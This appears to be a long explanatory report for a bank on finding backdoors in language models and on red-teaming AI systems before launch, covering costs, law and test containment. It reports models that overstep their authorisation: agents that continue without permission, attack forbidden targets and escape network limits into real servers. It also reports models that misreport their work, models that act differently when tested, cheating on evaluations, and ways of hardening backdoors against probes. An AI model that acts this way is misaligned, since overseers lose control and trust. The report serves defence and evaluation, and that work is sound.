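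In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models, with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, to compare methods of finding the trigger for a hidden behaviour. In their setup, the tester knows which behaviour to look for but has no training data or clean copy of the model. Gradient-based searches never recovered the planted trigger and found jailbreaks instead. A simpler method tested the real trigger alongside about 24,000 tokens and ranked them all by how often each caused the behaviour. The trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor.

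Hughes and colleagues put the trigger on the list themselves, so their test measures whether a tester would recognise it, which is easier than finding it. A search of the whole vocabulary would include any single-token trigger, but not a longer one. The ranking also means little for a model that misbehaves easily, such as one in which 97% of random tokens caused the behaviour.

Searching for a trigger is much easier if part of it is enough to activate the backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that one token of a longer trigger activated the backdoor about half the time in a very small model. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also reports harmful answers to substitute trigger words. But when Souly and colleagues tested backdoors with similar-looking triggers, the backdoors rarely activated. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker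 could train a model to ignore inexact triggers, and they didn't test their scanner on such a model.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a method for reading a token of the trigger from the weights without running the model. The method succeeded on all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, but on none of the 16 models where the attacker knew how it worked. In eight of those 16, the attacker used random noise to mislead the method, and the backdoor still worked every time.

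### Internal activations

A tester can also look for signs of a backdoor in the model's internal activity as it processes a prompt, usually with a probe, a small classifier trained on that activity. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), probes detected with an AUROC above 99% when sleeper agents were about to misbehave. This means a prompt with the trigger scored higher than one without it more than 99% of the time. Some of these probes were trained on general examples without the trigger.

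That result is impressive, but a probe can flag a backdoor only when a prompt activates it. This makes it more useful for monitoring a deployed model than for vetting one before purchase. If triggers are rare, most of its alarms may still be false, as with the bank's filter.

A developer who can detect a trigger may still be unable to disable it. *LLM Forensics* (2026) found internal features that identified known triggers almost perfectly, but not all of them controlled the behaviour. Qin, Hua and colleagues used similar features to work out topical triggers in toy models, but their methods failed in more realistic settings.

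Two 2026 papers on backdoor triggers that make a model switch languages reached different findings about where the backdoor sits in the model. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues) found that the triggers partly reuse the components that normally choose the language. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* found that the trigger's signal travels separately from the model's normal representation of language, so a probe for that representation would miss it. Both could be true, since one component can carry several signals. A tester who knows only what normal behaviour looks like inside the model may look for a backdoor in the wrong place.

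Attackers can also hide backdoors from probes. In *What the Model Cannot See* (2026), a hardened backdoor defeated last-layer probes in every model family trained with it, though a signal remained in the early layers.

### Comparison with a trusted base model

If the suspect model is a modified version of a well-known one, the buyer can compare the two. The scan in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* starts from differences in the weights and adds activation probes, a search for triggers and a check of the outputs. A change to a few weights should stand out if the supplier claims to have changed nothing. Such a change is harder to interpret after honest fine-tuning, which can alter weights throughout the model.

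*An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) assumes that people who download models usually can't compare them with the originals. That seems too pessimistic for copies of popular open-weight models, whose originals anyone can download. But the comparison can't reveal a backdoor that was already in the original.

Hughes and colleagues tested an attack that trains the backdoored model to match the original's internal activity on ordinary prompts. The attack worked fairly well for a backdoor that made answers negative, succeeding about 68% of the time on average after they excluded an 8-billion-parameter model that the training had ruined. It mostly failed for a backdoor that turned off refusals, and average success fell from about 39% to 9%. Comparing a model with its base model therefore makes some backdoors harder to build, even when the attacker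 knows about the comparison.

### Behavioural tests

In *ToxScreen*, the backdoored models' average benchmark scores stayed within about 2.5 percentage points of a clean model's. Scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, moved by up to 10 points. But they rose for some backdoors and fell for others, and a buyer without a matching clean model wouldn't know what score to expect.

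Some backdoors affect a model's behaviour even when the exact trigger is absent. Two of the models with a backdoor that turned off refusals complied with 23% and 45% of harmful requests without the trigger. Another model, trained to react to phrases about Joe Biden, also reacted to Donald Trump and Barack Obama, in up to 97% of tests. A company that cares about particular people, products or dates should therefore compare the model's answers to prompts that mention them with its answers to prompts that don't.

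Such testing is less useful when the trigger is an arbitrary string, even if the tester knows the model has a backdoor. zxsimon's *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* describes a puzzle in which the trading firm Jane Street published three backdoored models with 671 billion parameters each. Contestants had the full weights and could inspect the models' activations, but sending large numbers of varied prompts didn't work.

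### Few confirmed cases

All the backdoored models in these studies came from researchers or, in Jane Street's case, the organisers of a puzzle. Few cases of criminals using a backdoor in the weights have been confirmed. The malicious uploads to Hugging Face in 2026 used code and altered templates, which are much easier to make than backdoored weights.

One reason to think the threat is modest is that an attacker has to get a lot right. Anthropic argues that the main difficulty is getting poisoned documents into the training data, and that the backdoor must then survive later training and any defences aimed at it. It calls poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" because the defender can inspect the data and the model after the attacker has committed to a design.

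The lack of confirmed cases is decent evidence that backdoors are not widely used, even though a good one would be hard to confirm and the available scanners miss many kinds. An attacker gets nothing from a backdoor until it does something, so if many attackers were using them, some victims would probably have traced the damage back to a model by now. The lack of cases is much weaker evidence against a backdoor kept for one valuable target.

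### What a buyer can conclude

A buyer without the training data can't show that a model has no backdoor, but can rule out some ways of adding one. If the file's hash matches the one the original developer published, nobody altered the weights after release. The buyer still has to trust the developer and its data, but doesn't have to trust anyone who has since copied the model. Downloading the original and repeating the fine-tuning is usually safer than using a fine-tuned copy from an unknown account.

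A clean scan is weaker evidence that a model is safe if the attacker prepared for the scan. Suppose 1% of models from a certain kind of publisher have backdoors. If a scanner catches 88% of them and never raises a false alarm, a model that passes has about a 0.12% chance of having one. If attackers know the method and it catches only 10%, the chance is still 0.9%, barely lower than before the scan.

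Finding a suspected trigger doesn't prove that a model has a backdoor, because the search may have found an ordinary jailbreak. The tester should try the trigger on fresh prompts and on an unrelated model. If it works on both models, it is more likely to be a jailbreak.

### Controls that work without finding the trigger

Hu and colleagues recommend checking an agent's actions before they run, because the agent has to issue the harmful command whatever the trigger was. A sandbox without open internet access would have stopped their backdoor from downloading its script. Access checks on the server and human approval of payments work the same way whether or not the model has a backdoor. Input filters are much weaker here, because a trigger can be an ordinary file path that the user needs to mention.

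CaMeL's fixed plan gives less protection here, because the model that writes the plan may have the backdoor, and the user's own request may contain the trigger. The checks on each tool call still apply.

None of this stops a model from giving bad advice or writing insecure code, so a company also needs to check the output, for example with a program that finds security flaws or a second model from a different developer. The developer matters because two models fine-tuned from the same original could share a backdoor.

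Testers can check the controls on actions without a backdoored model. They can replace the model with a simple program that issues harmful tool calls on cue and see which ones get through.

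## When to red-team before launch

Replacing the model with a simple program takes a developer an afternoon. A red team takes several weeks and costs far more, and the launch has to wait for it. A company should pay for one when

p × d × f × L > C

Here p is the chance that the system has a serious flaw, d is the chance that testing finds it, f is the chance that the company then fixes it, L is the loss that the fix prevents, and C is the cost of testing and delay.

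Suppose the bank puts these at 20%, 60%, 80% and $5 million for its assistant. The test is then worth 0.20 × 0.60 × 0.80 × $5 million = $480,000. If the testers and a three-week delay cost $150,000, the bank should run the test. The table shows how far each number could move, with the others unchanged, before the test would only break even.

| Input | Bank's estimate | Break-even value |
|---|---|---|
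| Chance of a serious flaw | 20% | 6.25% |
| Chance of finding it | 60% | 18.75% |
| Chance of fixing it | 80% | 25% |
| Loss averted | $5 million | $1.56 million |
| Cost of testing and delay | $150,000 | $480,000 |

Errors in these estimates multiply, so they can erase even a margin this large. If the first two estimates are both double the true values, the test is worth only $120,000 and the bank should skip it.

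The bank can get the cost from quotes and the fix rate from its own records of past faults. It can estimate d by planting flaws and counting how many the testers find. However, finding six out of ten would be consistent with a true rate between 26% and 88%, and real flaws may be harder to find than ones the staff thought of. The chance of a flaw is hard to estimate because that is what the test is supposed to find out. Before the test, the bank can only use a rate from similar launches.

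The loss is probably the hardest to estimate, because rare disasters can make up most of the average. An average loss of about $5 million could come from a 95% chance of losing $500,000 and a 5% chance of losing $90 million. Someone who left out the disaster would value the test at $48,000 and cancel it. A bank that ignores its customers' losses will also test too little.

The bank can use the same calculation to decide when to stop. If three more weeks would raise the chance of finding the flaw from 60% to 70%, the expected benefit would be 0.20 × 0.10 × 0.80 × $5 million, or $80,000, which is less than the $150,000 the extra weeks would cost.

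### Triggers for a full test

Since nobody will estimate five numbers for every software update, a company can agree in advance which changes require a red team unless someone gives a written reason to skip it.

| Trigger | Why it matters | The bank's assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing a model's weights | The company can't recall copies or force anyone to install a fix | No, since the bank keeps its fine-tuned weights |
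| Access to money or private data | One flaw can cause a large loss | Yes |
| Untrusted text combined with tools | A stranger's text can cause an action | Yes, through uploaded letters |
| Dangerous capability | People outside the company bear the harm | Probably not, since anyone can already download the base model |
| New model, tool, data source or supplier | Earlier results may no longer apply | Yes, at launch and after each such change |

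The first trigger matters most to developers. Testing before launch is a company's last chance to prevent losses from a flaw if it publishes the model's weights, but prevents only a month's losses if the company can repair the flaw on its own servers within a month.

The last trigger will come up often, so the test should match the change. A new payment tool needs testing by human attackers. For a corrected help page, the bank can rerun its saved attacks. A new supplier also needs to go through the vetting procedure for third-party components. Developers do something similar. For example, OpenAI reran jailbreaks from earlier testing periods against GPT-6 Astra, then used its newest automated attackers to look for others.

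Cheaper automated tests are enough when little can go wrong. Suppose the bank also has a chatbot that only answers questions from public help pages, and that a serious flaw would cost $100,000. With the other estimates unchanged, a full red team would be worth $9,600, far less than it costs. An automated run that costs $5,000 and finds 40% of serious flaws would be worth $6,400.

### What the law requires

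Some companies have to test regardless of the calculation's result. A duty to test requires someone to look for failures in the system, while a duty to be audited requires an independent party to check the company's work or its claims. An audit doesn't replace a test, because an auditor could confirm, without attacking anything, that the company followed its testing procedure.

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate, robust and secure against threats including data poisoning, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality. It doesn't mention red teaming, but Article 9 explicitly requires testing before a system is sold or used. The EU postponed these rules in 2026. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses listed in the Act, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The bank's assistant is probably not high-risk, but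 it would be if the bank let it assess loan applicants.

Article 55 covers the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act treats as posing systemic risk. Their developers must evaluate them, "including conducting and documenting adversarial testing". This duty has applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce it since August 2026. A bank that uses such a model does not have this duty.

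The article doesn't require an outside tester, but the EU also has a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to use independent external evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone qualified. The code suggests at least 20 business days as a reasonable time for most evaluations.

American state laws rely more on disclosure:

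- **California.** Since January 2026, large frontier developers have had to publish and follow their own framework for assessing catastrophic risks. Before releasing a new model, they must summarise the results and disclose how far they used outside evaluators. The law doesn't require them to use any, but it does forbid materially misleading statements about these risks.
- **New York.** The RAISE Act follows California's approach closely and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will have to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours.
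- **Illinois.** The state's law on AI in employment, in force since January 2026, forbids employers to use AI in ways that discriminate, whether or not they intended to. It doesn't prescribe a test, but an employer that never tested its system would have difficulty knowing whether it complied.

Under the Digital Operational Resilience Act, banks in the EU must test the systems behind their critical functions every year. Regulators can also require large banks to undergo a simulated attack by skilled testers at least every three years.

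### Capability thresholds

Under California's law, developers set their own thresholds. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels, High and Critical. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown vulnerabilities across many well-protected systems without human help, or carry out new kinds of attack when given only a broad goal. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), its published account of how it tested that family of models, rates them High in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry. GPT-6 Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach Critical in cybersecurity. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI slowed its release to add safety testing.

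OpenAI can still launch a model that crosses a threshold, but it requires more safeguards. At the Critical threshold, these begin before release. According to the Dukakis Institute, Astra had to pass an alignment evaluation before OpenAI's staff could use it, and OpenAI paused internal work that didn't meet the new rules.

Other developers use similar words for different levels. Google DeepMind's "critical capability levels" mostly mark where a model would substantially help someone cause severe harm, so they are closer to OpenAI's High than to its Critical. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has its own thresholds, but since February 2026 the policy has no longer committed Anthropic to pause when it lacks a significant lead over competitors.

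Test scores don't settle which side of a threshold a model is on, either. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the private testing company Irregular, reports that Astra solved 39% of the hard challenges in one suite, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none in the hardest category, Elite. OpenAI still rated Astra Critical. That was a cautious reading of mixed evidence, and a company in more of a hurry could probably have defended a lower rating.

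### Two release decisions

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but dropped the plan. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that in internal tests the model sometimes continued a task without asking permission, used outside tools when that was unsafe, and gave users inaccurate accounts of what it had done. It was also less inclined to give up on difficult tasks, which OpenAI wanted. ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and reporting its work.

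This is good evidence that testing can stop a launch, since OpenAI gave up a planned product in a very competitive market. But the tests may not have been the only reason. OpenAI was already under heavy scrutiny, and three days before news of the decision, it had disclosed that an agent in training got around its network restrictions. OpenAI didn't tell ITPro whether it would keep using the model internally, where most of the year's incidents occurred.

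By contrast, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September despite a worrying result in pre-launch tests by an outside tester, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that, in simulated cyber tasks, Astra completed an unrequested supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In some runs it did so after being told that any target not on the list was out of bounds. Yet OpenAI reported that Astra was better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope, citing a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal tasks for its coding agent.

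Both findings could be right. Astra may behave better than Sol on ordinary programming and worse on a difficult attack exercise, especially since AISI ran its tests without OpenAI's standard safeguards. A company that saw only one result would have a badly incomplete picture.

Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) describes the launch of the successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. The model's system card, as quoted by the Substack writer thezvi, says that OpenAI found "regressions in jailbreak resistance" and changed which high-risk requests the model refuses. thezvi says this "partly mitigated" the problem. The regression matters because the previous model had improved so much. On one of its own sets of cyber jailbreaks, OpenAI had measured refusals of 91.5% for GPT-6 Astra, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Progress on one model doesn't necessarily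 carry over to the next, which is a strong argument for keeping old attacks and rerunning them.

A partial fix also reduces the value of testing. If a repair removes only half of the expected loss, the bank's $480,000 becomes $240,000.

It's hard to tell whether OpenAI applied the same standard to both models. The company had withheld 6.1 partly because of how the model reported its work, and according to the card for 6.2, that model is more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting. 6.1 may have been much worse, but Jain's statement gave no figure for the bar, so outsiders can't compare the two.

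### Who tests, and who can say no

A company's own staff have the best access and can start red-teaming earliest, but they work for the people who want to launch. Outsiders are more independent, but they usually have less access, less time and no power to block the launch.

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal tests on the other's models through the public API, with some external filters relaxed. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often helped simulated users with clearly harmful requests. OpenAI (2025) found that Claude models resisted jailbreaks less well than its own reasoning models and refused to answer up to 70% of the time on some factual tests.

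Those models are old now, and neither company claimed a precise comparison. OpenAI tested Claude with some prompts that people had used to attack OpenAI's own models, so those prompts may have missed weaknesses specific to Claude. But each company learned something from scenarios it hadn't written. The exchange could not have stopped a launch, because every model in it was already public.

| | 2025 exchange | Government testing |
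|---|---|---|
| Models | Already public | Often before release |
| Access | Public API with some filters relaxed; Anthropic couldn't use tests that needed private reasoning | Varies by agreement; AISI has tested with cyber filters off |
| Special strength | Another developer's methods | Knowledge of national security threats |
| Independence | Competitors, who exchanged results before publishing | Separate from the industry, but dependent on it for access |
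| Power over the launch | None | Usually advice or a request |

NIST describes an early government test in which American and British institutes had limited time with OpenAI's o1 model and shared their findings before its release in December 2024. The Shepparton News notes that AISI still depends on voluntary agreements with developers. But governments can have influence without a legal veto. When OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 to the US government, officials asked it to release the model to a small group of partners first, and OpenAI agreed.

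How long testers have can change the result. AISI's hardest simulated company network, Zero Energy, has no planted route for an attacker. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra took control in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the median run took 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra. A tester who stopped every run after a day would have missed at least half of GPT-6 Astra's successes.

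The network had no human defenders, the models' safeguards were off, and a setup error gave the models more internal access than AISI intended, so the result doesn't show that they could break into any well-defended company. AISI published the result about two weeks after GPT-6.2's launch.

Safeguard tests also benefit from more time. In December 2025, DSIT, the British government department that oversees AISI, reported in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* that the time needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen from minutes to several hours between model generations. AISI still found a way past every system it tested. An afternoon of testing, long enough to break the older model, might therefore have missed the jailbreak in the newer one.

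Outside testers don't always agree. For GPT-6.2 Astra, thezvi reports that OpenAI's own tests showed little change in biological capability since GPT-6, while Sequitur Research found large improvements and SecureBio found mixed results. Using several evaluators reveals this uncertainty, but someone still has to decide how to respond to it.

At the bank, that person shouldn't be the manager responsible for the launch date. Before testing begins, the bank should write down which results would block the launch, such as any unauthorised payment or one customer's data appearing in another's session. An executive could still overrule the testers, but would have to sign a record of the risk being accepted.

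### Keeping the test contained

Testing a capable agent can cause harm. In July 2026, OpenAI agents got past network restrictions during an evaluation and into Hugging Face's production systems. SC Media reports that the agents ran code on 41 of the company's servers and reached private repositories and credentials.

AISI had a separate incident later that month. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a cyber exercise with seven models. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Nine of those runs used Anthropic's Mythos 5, which had 43 runs overall, and the other used GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent used false identities to try to get malicious code into a public software project. A human maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

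AISI had given the agents internet access to measure what a capable attacker could do, so they had not escaped from a sandbox. It had also turned off the developers' cyber filters, and it had not told the agents to leave real people alone. Some task instructions contained an error that made the exercise seem impossible without going outside its scope, but agents also misbehaved in some correctly configured runs. AISI can't yet say how far the agents understood that their targets were real.

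Clearer instructions would probably help, but GPT-6 Astra's simulated attacks on forbidden targets suggest that they're not enough. Technical limits are more reliable:

- Block the internet by default and provide local copies of the tools that the agent needs.
- Use accounts and passwords that don't work anywhere outside the test.
- Check that the task has a permitted solution.
- Run a monitor that can stop the agent without waiting for staff.

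The speed of detection and shutdown needs its own test. In OpenAI's September training incident, the monitor raised an alarm after 15 minutes, but Mint reports that the run continued for about two and a half hours. AISI ended all its runs within an hour of the alert on 28 July, but the behaviour had begun on 25 July. Before using a capable model, testers can run a harmless program in its place, have it try to contact an outside server, and measure how long the environment takes to block it and shut it down.

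Isolation makes a test less realistic, since a real attacker has the internet, but the loss of realism seems acceptable. The Zero Energy tests that AISI ran with the internet off were still informative, and a harmless local copy of a website can replace much of what an agent would otherwise look up. The bank has an easier task, because its test assistant needs invented customers, simulated payments and email that stays on the test server.

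Hiring an outside tester doesn't remove the need for these checks. ITPro names Irregular as the source of misconfigurations behind incidents at Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. Outside testers' access can also attract thieves. Compare the Cloud's *RUSI report finds AI safety evaluations riddled with security gaps* describes a British security think tank's study, which found that evaluators' access to unreleased models varied enormously and followed no common framework. A company should therefore agree with its testers on who holds the credentials, when they expire, and who can shut everything down.

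### The "security theatre" objection

Critics argue that much red teaming exists to reassure people. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), Feffer, Sinha and colleagues found little agreement on what red teaming covers or what testers should report, and warned that presenting it as a cure for every risk comes close to "security theatre". A company can choose friendly testers, give them a week, keep the bad results private and still announce that experts red-teamed the product.

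Models that recognise tests make this objection stronger. According to the GPT-6.2 card, the new Astra showed more signs of knowing it was being evaluated than its predecessor did. thezvi suspects that this awareness lowered its scores on some biology tests, deliberately or not, which would explain why evaluators got such different results, though the tests may simply measure different skills. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, a clean result is weaker evidence of how it will behave with customers. Cheating can also inflate scores, so a high score may not reflect the skill that the test was meant to measure. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

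Defenders of red teaming can point to changes it caused. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 and altered GPT-6.2's refusals after tests found problems, and universal jailbreaks became harder to find as developers worked with AISI. A test can be useful without finding every flaw. In the bank's calculation, the test is worth more than three times its cost even if testers miss 40% of serious flaws.

The critics are right, though, that customers learn almost nothing from an announcement that a company red-teamed its system unless it includes the threat model, the testers' access, the time they had and their findings. One sign of a serious test is that the company decided beforehand which results would delay the launch. If no result could delay it, the testing may still help engineers, but it isn't a release check.

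### Bounties and testing after launch

Attackers keep trying after a red team's contract ends. A bug bounty pays outsiders who report flaws under published rules, so the company pays for findings instead of hours. It also attracts people with skills that nobody thought to hire. In a public contest, people beat every one of Nasr and colleagues' challenges, which is a good argument for opening testing to outsiders.

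Suppose the bank pays $10,000 for each serious flaw, receives four valid reports in a year and spends $60,000 on staff to check submissions. The programme costs $100,000. If each flaw had a 5% chance of causing the $5 million loss, fixing all four would prevent $1 million in expected losses. The bank needs the staff because most submissions will probably be duplicates, harmless oddities or mistakes, and if it can't read them quickly, it will leave real flaws unfixed.

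The rules need some care. Participants should get test accounts with invented money, a list of systems they may attack, and a written promise that the bank won't sue people who follow the rules. The bank should also say whether a jailbreak that produces an embarrassing answer qualifies, or only one that exposes data or causes an action. (Bounties can pay for tests as well as flaws. AISI launched one in 2024 for new evaluations of dangerous capabilities.)

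A bounty can't replace testing before launch when one exploited flaw would do irreversible harm. Participants usually have only black-box access, so they're unlikely to find a backdoor with an unusual trigger. Few reports may just mean few participants, and participants can miss flaws. Those in Anthropic's prize programme failed to find a universal jailbreak in a system that experts later broke.

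Testing needs to continue after launch because attacks improve even when the product stays the same. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated method that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. A system that passed its launch test in January would not have been tested against it.

After launch, the bank can rerun its saved attacks every night and add each new one that a customer, bounty participant or red teamer finds. It should also rerun them before every model update and compare the results with the current version's. If an attack that used to fail starts to succeed and could move money or expose data, the bank should turn off the affected tool until someone has fixed it. Before launch, the bank can test this shutoff by checking that the assistant loses the tool within minutes and that customers can still freeze a card by phone.
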